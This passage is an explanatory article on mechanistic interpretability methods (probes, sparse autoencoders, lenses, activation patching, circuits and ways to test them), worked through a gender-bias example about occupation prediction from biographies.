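# Interpretability for Auditing Training Data and Making AI Models More Efficient

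## What inside a model can be read?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a model gets from its input to its output. A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, are learned from data. Anyone who has the weights can print every number the network computes, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent. Older interpretability methods work from outside the network, estimating which parts of an input mattered most to the output. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network's internal computation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe its aim as finding the components that cause a given behaviour. Researchers developed interpretability methods to explain outputs, and now also use them to study training data and make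 models more efficient to run.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. These models take some text, such as the unfinished sentence "The surgeon finished the operation and washed her", and score every candidate for the next piece of it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. The length of the list varies between models. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers.

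Each layer begins with attention. An attention head working on the token "her" computes a query from the numbers at "her" and a key from the numbers at each token up to that point. The dot product of the query and a key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how well they match. After scaling, a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the numbers at "her". In the example sentence, one head might put most of its weight on "washed" and another on "surgeon". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this movement of information between tokens as the basic job of a head, and shows that separate sets of model weights determine where a head reads from and what it copies.

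A feedforward block then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies the outputs by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector that adds more of a fixed vector to the token's numbers when the input matches its pattern more closely.

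Heads and feedforward blocks only ever add to a token's numbers. The running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation steps, one layer turns a token's numbers x into x″ as follows:

x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the feedforward block on x′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's sum by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "hands" should get the highest one if the model predicts correctly.

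Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit for "hands" can be split into contributions from the starting numbers, each head and each feedforward block. For example, a logit of 9 might include 1 from the starting numbers of "her", 5 from the heads and 3 from the feedforward blocks. This split shows only direct contributions, so it leaves out the effect a head in layer 3 has by changing what every later layer receives.

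An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token or, in an image model, for one patch of the image. A model's representation of something is the way it encodes that thing in its activations.

### From neurons to directions

Some neurons roughly stand for one concept, but others respond to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing it fire.

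One explanation is a shortage of room. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain roughly 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers to carry their results. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was present only rarely, the network stored more than two along overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes some interference, but not often, because two rare concepts seldom appear together. The theory in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) suggests that the number of concepts stored this way can grow exponentially with the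 number of neurons, even if a simple linear readout has to recover each one.

Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still mixed concepts. A small calculation of theirs shows why. Suppose that four equally common contexts, A to D, each call for a different next token, and that the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model gets A right and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that mixes contexts.

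Concepts that do not correspond to individual neurons may still correspond to directions. A direction is a vector in activation space, or a fixed combination of many numbers, and moving along it makes a concept more or less present. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts the standard example from word representations, in which subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives about the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". A common way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that do not.

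The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that many concepts correspond to roughly linear directions. It is an empirical regularity with exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. A single line could not represent this cycle, because the last day has to sit next to the first. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out which day falls a given number of days after another, which the researchers confirmed by deliberately changing the circles inside the models. A circle still lies in a flat two-dimensional plane, so this is an exception to "one direction per concept" more than to linearity itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) seems about right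 in concluding that the strong claim that all concepts are clean, universal directions is "almost certainly false", but that a direction is a useful approximation for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other concepts.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from activations. In its usual linear form it has a weight vector w and an offset b, and estimates the probability of the property from the activation x as

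p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build a probe for "this text is in French", a researcher collects activations on French and English texts, fits w and b on most of them, and checks the accuracy on the remainder.

The direction that best reads a concept may differ from the one that produces it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that a probe's weights and a vector added to an activation are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In a made-up two-dimensional example, one concept pushes activations along (1, 0) and an unrelated concept pushes them along (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) produces the first concept. A probe that measures the first concept while ignoring the second needs the weights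 (1, −1), which give 1 on the first vector and 0 on the second.

A probe also needs someone to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and it builds the dictionary itself. Each item is a feature. In the form that Cirillo and colleagues give, an activation x with d numbers becomes a code h with n numbers, where n is larger than d, and then an approximation x̂ of the original:

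encode and sparsify: h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruct: x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and the entries of h are how strongly each feature is active. The loss has one term for reconstruction error and one for the sum of the entries of h, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. Some designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest entries.

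In a toy example with invented numbers, the activation is x = (4, 3), and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The encoder computes −2, −1 and 4.8, which ReLU turns into h = (0, 0, 4.8), so only the third feature is active. The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88), with a squared error of 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.48 and the total loss is 0.52. The code (4, 3, 0) would reconstruct x perfectly, but it uses two features, and its penalty of 0.7 would make the total loss higher. Training the SAE therefore favors the single feature. If that feature tends to fire on text about surgery, it gives a readable description of x, whose two numbers meant nothing by themselves.

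Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from a block of 512 neurons and mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 65,536 features at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. It is not known whether such features are units of the model's own computation or a convenient description of it. SAEs can often do worse than simple linear methods, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026).

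### How features get their labels

Researchers use language models to describe features because nobody can read the evidence for tens of thousands of them by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the tokens that activated it, and asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for a short description. One feature was active in passages about being forced to retreat and wanting to circle back, and Llama's description was prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return. The researchers put the cost at $200 per million features.

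It helps to show the labelling model text that does not activate the feature as well as text that does, since a description of the activating passages alone may fit nearly any text. Jiang and colleagues use 10 random phrases of each kind. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) likewise asks the model for the concept that is present in one set and absent from the other. It then asks the model whether the label applies to each of several fresh examples, and discards features whose labels predict the activations poorly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the most strongly activating passages are clear but miss the weaker cases, while labels based on an even spread of activation strengths can be too vague to be useful. Some features are hard to label this way. One in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words to do with reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description.

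A label can pass these checks without being specific to its feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) shows that many distinct features receive the same explanation, and estimates that the average label supplies only about 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. Checks that only test whether a label separates activating from non-activating text cannot detect this problem, so labels are best treated as hypotheses about features.

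Researchers can use activations from a model other than the one they want to understand. Jiang and colleagues run documents through a reader model, used only for its activations, and describe each document by the highest value each feature reaches in it. They can do this whether a person or a model wrote the document.

### What training data teaches

A language model first learns from a large body of general text. Developers then shape its behaviour with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually comes afterwards and trains the model on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses, and a person or another model has marked one response as chosen and the other as rejected. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected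 one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The pairs don't record why a response was chosen, so if the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, the model may well learn to be long-winded.

These unintended lessons come in several kinds, which online biographies can illustrate. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that guess a person's occupation from a biography. Their dataset holds 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations, according to *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). Suppose that 85 in every 100 surgeons' biographies use "he". This is a skew in the data, and it exists whether or not anyone trains a model. The skew makes "he" a clue to "surgeon", although the designers want the classifier to go by the work a person does. A spurious correlation is a clue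 like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model should learn. If the classifier uses the clue and so overlooks women who are surgeons, it has a biased association, which is a learned link between a social group and an attribute that affects, or could affect, how the model treats people.

The usual measure is the true positive rate, the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports a higher rate for biographies with he/him than for those with she/her. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, across occupations, such gaps correlate with the existing gender imbalance. Some of the bias remained after they deleted first names and pronouns, because other words served as proxies for gender.

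A skew may not produce a biased association, since a classifier may ignore the pronouns. Some spurious correlations don't involve a social group. For example, Jiang and colleagues noticed that responses to maths prompts in the SFT data of a model called Tulu-3 often contained "I hope it is correct", and the trained model had picked up the phrase.

Researchers use readings of activations mainly for three purposes. They explain an output by tracing it to the heads, neurons or features that contributed to it. They audit for associations like the surgeon's pronoun, either in a dataset before training or in the model afterwards. They also make models more efficient, since the readings can help show which parts and training examples a model can do without.

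## How do internal representations explain an output?

Suppose a language model is given the text "She trained in Leeds and now looks after patients on a surgical ward as a" and scores "nurse" above "doctor" for the next word. Interpretability methods examine the computation that produced those scores. Asking the model for a reason would only produce more text, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary training does nothing to tie such text to the computation behind the answer.

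The numbers for this biography are all invented. Let the logit be 8.0 for "nurse" and 6.0 for "doctor", so that the quantity to explain is

D = logit("nurse") − logit("doctor") = 2.0

Softmax turns a difference of 2 into a probability ratio of e², so "nurse" is about 7.4 times as likely as "doctor". Taking the difference also cancels any effect that raises both words' scores equally, which includes part of the effect of the hospital setting. If the biography starts with "He" instead, D is 0.4. Changing the pronoun changes D by 1.6, but this comparison doesn't show how the pronoun affects the score inside the model.

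### Which words mattered?

Input attribution scores each input token by its effect on the output. The simplest version uses the gradient of D with respect to the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for that token. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change, so it can misstate the token's total effect. For example, as the embedding of "She" moves gradually from a neutral value to its real one, D might rise with a slope of 2 for the first half of the way and then level off. The word has then added 1 to D, but the gradient at the real input is zero.

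Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along the whole path. Write T for the token's embedding, T₀ for the neutral baseline and S for the number of steps. In the form that Madsen and colleagues use, the token's score is

φ = (1/S) × Σ (T − T₀) · ∇D, with ∇D evaluated at T₀ + (s/S)(T − T₀) for s = 1, …, S

In the example, the path has length 1 and the average slope along it is 1, so the score is 1, which is correct. If all tokens move along their paths together and the steps are small enough, the scores add up to D for the real text minus D for the baseline text.

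The choice of baseline changes what the scores measure. If the baseline is a text made only of neutral embeddings, with D = 0.2, the scores must add up to 1.8, perhaps 1.1 for "She", 0.5 for "patients", 0.4 for "ward" and −0.2 for everything else. If the baseline is the "He" biography, "She" receives the full 1.6, because every other word is identical to its baseline and scores zero. An auditor who suspects gender bias probably wants the second set of scores, because they compare "She" with "He" rather than with a neutral embedding that leaves the gender unspecified.

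Neutral baselines are hard to find in ordinary language models. These models haven't learned to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information, so their output on them may reveal little about what a word contributed. Madsen and colleagues train their own model to fill in masked tokens, so it learns to treat the mask as missing information. But the model trains on the mask and on the word, never on a blend of the two, so they overstate when they claim that the whole path from the mask to the word consists of states from training.

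### Reading the middle layers

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. A researcher multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the unembedding matrix. At the final "a" of the biography, the highest-scoring word might be "hospital" at layer 12, "woman" at layer 18 and "nurse" from layer 25 onward. Cirillo and colleagues describe a speech-emotion study that compared such early predictions with the final one and found that fine-tuning contributed most in the deeper layers.

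The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes words in the same coordinates. This is roughly true near the end of a model and much less so earlier. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the change of coordinates with a Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the stream at one token would alter the last layer's stream at that token and at all later ones. Each measurement is a matrix of gradients, called a Jacobian. They average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer, and read an activation h as

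softmax(W_U × norm(J h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual normalisation. Setting J to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the result lists the words that an activation generally tends to make the model produce, now or later, whatever its role in this prompt.

The researchers applied the method to Anthropic's Claude models. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the readings from the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readings show 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. An older alternative, the tuned lens, fits a matrix for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to skip such intermediate steps and show the answer.

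They also used the lens to change the model's activations. Each word has its own lens vector, so they could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in an activation without changing the rest. This changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that need a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer directly, which is evidence that the swaps don't work simply because the "spider" vector contains a little of "8".

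The lens produces a list of single tokens with no grammar, so if it shows "woman", "patient" and "nurse" for the biography, the reader can't tell whether the woman is the nurse or the patient. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense either.

### Does a concept push the score?

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which dates from 2018, lets a researcher define a concept by examples, whether or not the vocabulary has a word for it. To test "female", the researcher collects biographies of women and a comparison set, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. The probe's weights form the concept activation vector v. For each biography in a test set, the researcher then computes the directional derivative

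∇D · v

where ∇D is the gradient of D with respect to the activation. (The usual version takes the logit of one class in place of D.) A positive value means that a small step toward "female" would favor "nurse" over "doctor". The TCAV score is the share of biographies with a positive value, so 83 out of 100 gives 0.83.

A TCAV score measures a tendency across many inputs and doesn't explain any single output. It also ignores the size of each effect, so 83 tiny effects and 83 large ones get the same score. Any two random sets of texts will produce some vector, so the score should be compared with scores for random concepts, which is one of several sanity checks for explanations.

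The probe's weights can also be the wrong direction for measuring a concept's effect. In the earlier example, the direction (1, 0) produces the concept and a probe with weights (1, −1) reads it. Suppose the gradient of D is (0.5, 0.8). Adding the concept raises D by 0.5 per unit, but the derivative along the probe's weights is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so TCAV would give the wrong sign. Using the difference between average activations as the direction avoids this error, provided the two sets of texts differ only in the concept.

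### Splitting the score, then removing a part

D splits into direct contributions just as a single logit does. Each head or feedforward block contributes the dot product of its output with W_nurse − W_doctor, the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces both the logit lens and several causal methods to this additive structure.

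An SAE allows a finer split. Suppose a model has 32 layers and an SAE reads the stream at the final "a" after layer 20. A feature labelled "female person" is active at 3.0, and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with W_nurse − W_doctor, so the feature's direct contribution is 3.0 × 0.3 = 0.9. To ablate the feature, the researcher subtracts 3.0 times its direction from the stream and reruns layers 21 to 32.

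| Source of D (invented numbers) | Original | Predicted after ablation | Measured after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Female person" feature | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Hospital work" feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the stream at layer 20 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Layers 21 to 32 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

D should fall by 0.9 but falls by only 0.4, because the later layers now receive a different input. For example, a head in layer 24 may add little when the stream contains the "female person" feature, but copy more from the token "She" when that feature is gone. Researchers call this self-repair. Normalisation can also contribute, since it rescales what remains in the stream.

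Ablation can also lower D by more than the calculated 0.9. If a later block uses the feature to add further support for "nurse", ablation removes that support too. The calculated contribution is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the measured effect. To isolate the direct path, the researcher can hold the outputs of layers 21 to 32 at their original values, which restores the predicted 1.1 if normalisation is also held fixed.

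Gurnee and colleagues found later layers rebuilding a concept. For 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, they built a vector for that step from average activations and split it in two. One part was a combination of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, and the other was the remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended on 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder again but held the concept's lens readings at their original values, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers writing the concept back into the part that the lens can read. The lens part had the larger effect despite its smaller share of the variance, so variance can be a misleading measure of importance.

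### Swapping activations between two biographies

Ablating a feature is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation during a run and measures the change in output. The replacement can be zeros, the average activation over a dataset, or the activation from a different input. Cirillo and colleagues call the last of these interchange ablation. Zeroing a head removes all the information it carries, not just gender, and may give later layers inputs unlike those in training. Substituting the activation from the "He" biography changes little except the gender.

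There are two ways to make this swap. Putting one head's "He" activation into the "She" run might lower D from 2.0 to 1.5. Putting its "She" activation into the "He" run might raise D from 0.4 to 1.3, restoring 0.9 of the 1.6 gap. The results can differ a lot if another head carries the same information. That head still supplies the information in the "She" run, which limits the drop in D. The "He" run has no other copy, so inserting the information has a larger effect.

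Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate the second kind of swap in an image transformer that classifies pictures of sound. They saved activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner and inserted them, one feedforward block at a time, into a run on a recording of rain. Patching any of the first three blocks changed the prediction, and patching the first raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753. They conclude that these early blocks are causally responsible for the prediction. But they tested one pair of recordings, and patching an early block alters the input to every later block, so the result doesn't show that the early blocks do the recognising.

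Patching takes a separate run for each component. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, testing every head takes 1,024 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each input and one backward pass to compute gradients. With f(x) for a component's activation on the "She" biography and f(x̃) for its activation on the "He" biography, the estimate is

ΔD ≈ ∂D/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

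If a head's output changes from (1.0, 2.0) to (0.2, 1.5) and the gradient is (0.25, 0.4), the estimate is 0.25 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The full patch above gave −0.5. The estimate extends a straight line from the original run, so it fails where the model's response curves, as a plain gradient does for a word. If softmax already gives "She" 99% of a head's attention, small changes barely move that weight and the gradient is close to zero, even when a full swap would redirect the attention. It makes sense to rank components by the estimate, which takes less compute, and then run full patches on the top ones. Developers also use attribution scores to choose which parts of a model to prune.

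### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a part of a model's network of computations that causes a particular behaviour. It includes the connections between components, so it shows how they work together, which a list of important components does not. The components can be attention heads and feedforward blocks, or SAE features. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features and their connections for one prompt.

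To build one, a researcher runs the prompt, records the active features at each layer, and fixes the attention weights at their observed values. With those weights fixed, attention is a linear operation, as Elhage and colleagues noted. The researcher then uses a gradient to calculate how much one feature adds to another's activation, which is the weight of the connection between them. The researcher drops the weak connections and follows the strong ones back from D to the words of the biography.

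Suppose the token "She" supplies 2.4 of the 3.0 units of the "female person" feature. Each unit adds 0.3 to D, so the route from "She" through that feature adds 2.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Another route, from "patients" and "ward" through the "hospital work" feature, might raise the logits of both "nurse" and "doctor" by a lot but their difference by only 0.5.

Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph shows what a head copied from "She" but not why the head attended to that word. Cirillo and colleagues warn that an SAE may have no feature for the concept under study, in which case the concept's effect ends up in an unlabelled error term or is spread over other features. The graph's weights come from gradients, so the whole graph is an estimate that still needs checking by ablation.

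### Present, used and sufficient

Information in a model can be present, used, or sufficient for an output, and people often conflate these three claims. Information is present if some method can read it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes the output. It is sufficient if supplying it in a stated context produces an output that would not otherwise occur there.

A probe might recover "Leeds" from the final "a" of the biography with 98% accuracy even though the town has no effect on D. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model can ignore a property that a probe recovers perfectly. Removing the "female person" feature lowers D by 0.4, so the model does use it. Inserting the feature into the "He" biography might raise D from 0.4 to 1.8, and the feature would then be enough to produce a clear preference for "nurse" there. It would be unlikely to do the same in a sentence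 about a gardener. Because of self-repair, an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a representation whenever it is present. They gave the model short passages in languages such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. The model named French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of García Márquez, as the author. Across eight passages, such answers changed on nearly every trial. However, the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted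 French sentence.

The model still uses the fact that a passage is Spanish when continuing it, so it must hold that information in some other form that the swap did not change. Because the model may hold the same information in several forms, a claim about whether it uses the information applies only to one particular representation.

A lens can also miss information that the model uses. In another experiment, the model continued texts with line breaks at a fixed width, which requires tracking line length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

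The most direct test of sufficiency replaced one word's vector with another's in prompts that asked for different facts. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps ranked the intended answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original word appeared only weakly in the lens, so the vector may often not have been the representation the model was using.

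Removing a gender signal from a classifier may not change any of its decisions, even if a probe found that signal in the activations.

### An exact split by design

All the methods so far explain a model after training. Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, instead trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to produce its scores through labelled concepts. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. The last transformer layer outputs a vector h, which would normally go straight to the unembedding matrix. In Steerling-8B it first passes through a concept module, which rewrites it as

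h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of the vectors for over 33,000 known concepts. These got their names before training, from an automated pipeline that labelled the training text. Another weighted sum, û, covers three times as many unknown concepts, which the model forms for itself and which have no names. The residual ε is whatever is left of h. Since the unembedding is linear, the logit of any word y with row W_y splits as

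logit(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

and the first two terms split further into one number per concept. For the biography, D = 2.0 might consist of 0.8 from a concept called "patient care", 0.4 from other known concepts, 0.6 from unknown ones and 0.2 from the residual.

The split is exact, and it also holds under intervention. If a researcher sets "patient care" to zero and keeps the other terms fixed, D falls by exactly 0.8, because there are no layers after the concept module to compensate for the change.

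But exactness is a weak property here, because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to h. The equation would stay exact even if someone replaced every concept vector with random numbers, because the residual would change to make up the difference. An ordinary transformer's score also splits exactly into contributions from heads and feedforward blocks once normalisation is fixed. A useful split has named parts and leaves a small residual, and whether Steerling-8B achieves this is an empirical question.

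On average, the concept module accounts for 87.6% of the combined absolute size of the three terms. This includes both known and unknown concepts, so the known concepts, which a person can read by name, account for less. A language model rated how well the words most promoted by each known concept fit its name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

A concept's name can also leave out some of what the concept encodes. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. In the biography, "patient care" could also encode gender. Its contribution of 0.8 would still be exact, but an auditor who read the name would miss the part that came from "She". Several parts of the training are meant to limit leakage, such as sometimes feeding the model the correct concept labels instead of its own estimates, but they don't rule it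 out.

The split also begins only after the last transformer layer, so it can show how strongly "patient care" was active, but not how the earlier layers computed that strength from "She", "patients" and "ward". Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say their guarantee covers particular questions about attribution, not every neuron or head. To connect concepts to words in the input, a user still needs integrated gradients or patching.

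Interventions made before the concept module are no more predictable than interventions in other models. When the team added concept vectors to the transformer layers of a late pretraining checkpoint, the method worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active in the module at any strength. The researchers attributed these failures to the lack of such interventions during training and added a steering phase to the next stage.

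The loss in performance seems moderate. Madsen and colleagues report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept module makes up about 4% of the parameters.

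## How can an explanation be tested?

The split in Steerling-8B adds up exactly no matter what its concepts are named, so a correct total doesn't show that an explanation is true. A test needs a prediction that could turn out wrong. For instance, if the "female person" feature raises the score for "nurse", removing the feature should lower that score, including on new biographies.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current ones fall short. One example is a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and no men have other jobs. A neuron that makes this model choose the masculine form might respond to doctors, which would mean the model is guessing gender from profession, or to men, which would mean it is just translating.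 A sentence about a male gardener could show which explanation is right, while text like the training data can't.

### Three standards for a circuit

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. To measure it for a circuit, researchers usually keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the model, and check how much of the behaviour survives. Let D again be the logit of "nurse" minus the logit of "doctor", now averaged over a set of biographies. Then

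share recovered = (D_circuit − D_ablated) / (D_model − D_ablated)

where D_model comes from the intact model, D_circuit from the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and D_ablated from the model with everything ablated. With invented values of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.4, the circuit recovers 1.4 / 1.6, or about 88%.

A higher share isn't always better. If the circuit leaves out a head that pushes toward "doctor", D_circuit might be 2.3 and the share 119%. Averaging can also hide errors. If the model gives 2.0 on each of two biographies and the circuit gives 3.0 and 1.0, the share is 100% even though the circuit is wrong on both. It therefore helps to also report the error on individual inputs.

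Wang, Variengien and colleagues used two further standards in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. One is completeness, which means that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups. Suppose head A copies information from "She", and head B does the same job only when A is missing. A circuit with A but not B may look faithful. Ablating A in the full model might lower D only from 2.0 to 1.7, because B takes over, while ablating A in the circuit lowers D from 1.8 to 0.5. This mismatch shows that the circuit lacks something. A full test would remove every group of parts from both the model and the circuit, but a circuit of 30 heads has over a billion such groups, so researchers test only a sample.

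A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous parts. For each part, there should be at least one group of other parts whose removal causes this part to make a large difference. Head B passes because it makes a large difference once A is gone. Without minimality, the other two standards would be trivial to meet, because the whole model is a faithful and complete circuit for anything it does.

### The choice of ablation

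The same circuit could recover a different share of the model's performance depending on whether the researcher replaces the activations outside it with zeros, an average or activations from another input (resampling).

| Replacement (invented numbers, D_model = 2.0) | D_ablated | D_circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Average over many biographies | 1.0 | 1.8 | 80% |
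| Activations from the "He" biography | 0.4 | 1.8 | 88% |

Because zeros can give the circuit's own heads unfamiliar inputs, the 50% may reflect damage to the circuit more than any missing parts.

An average keeps whatever the biographies have in common, such as the fact that a job title comes next, so the choice of dataset matters. If all the biographies are about women, the average still carries "female", and a circuit with no gender heads could score well.

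The "He" activations leave the hospital setting in place, so the 88% measures how well the circuit explains the effect of the pronoun, not the route from "patients" and "ward". None of the three scores is wrong, but a percentage means little unless the researcher also states which ablation was used. Two circuits can be compared only under the same ablation.

### Controls with nothing to find

Another kind of test applies the method where there is nothing for it to find. A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downward. This destroys what the classifier learned, so a map that explains the learned computation should change. Maps made from plain gradients did, but those from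 a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed much the same. A map can look convincing without depending on what a classifier learned, since even a simple edge detector would outline a bird in a photograph. Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and it may still be a poor explanation.

Probes need a different control, because a flexible probe can learn a task mostly by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To check a probe that tells verbs from other words, a researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, perhaps 1 for "ward" and 0 for "patient", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can only do this by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real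 task and 92% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The large probe's selectivity is 5 points and the linear probe's is 25, so the linear probe's success is better evidence that the activations make verbs easy to find. Neither result shows that the model uses this information.

### Do SAEs beat random dictionaries?

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model contains, so researchers can't check an SAE's features directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each artificial activation. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

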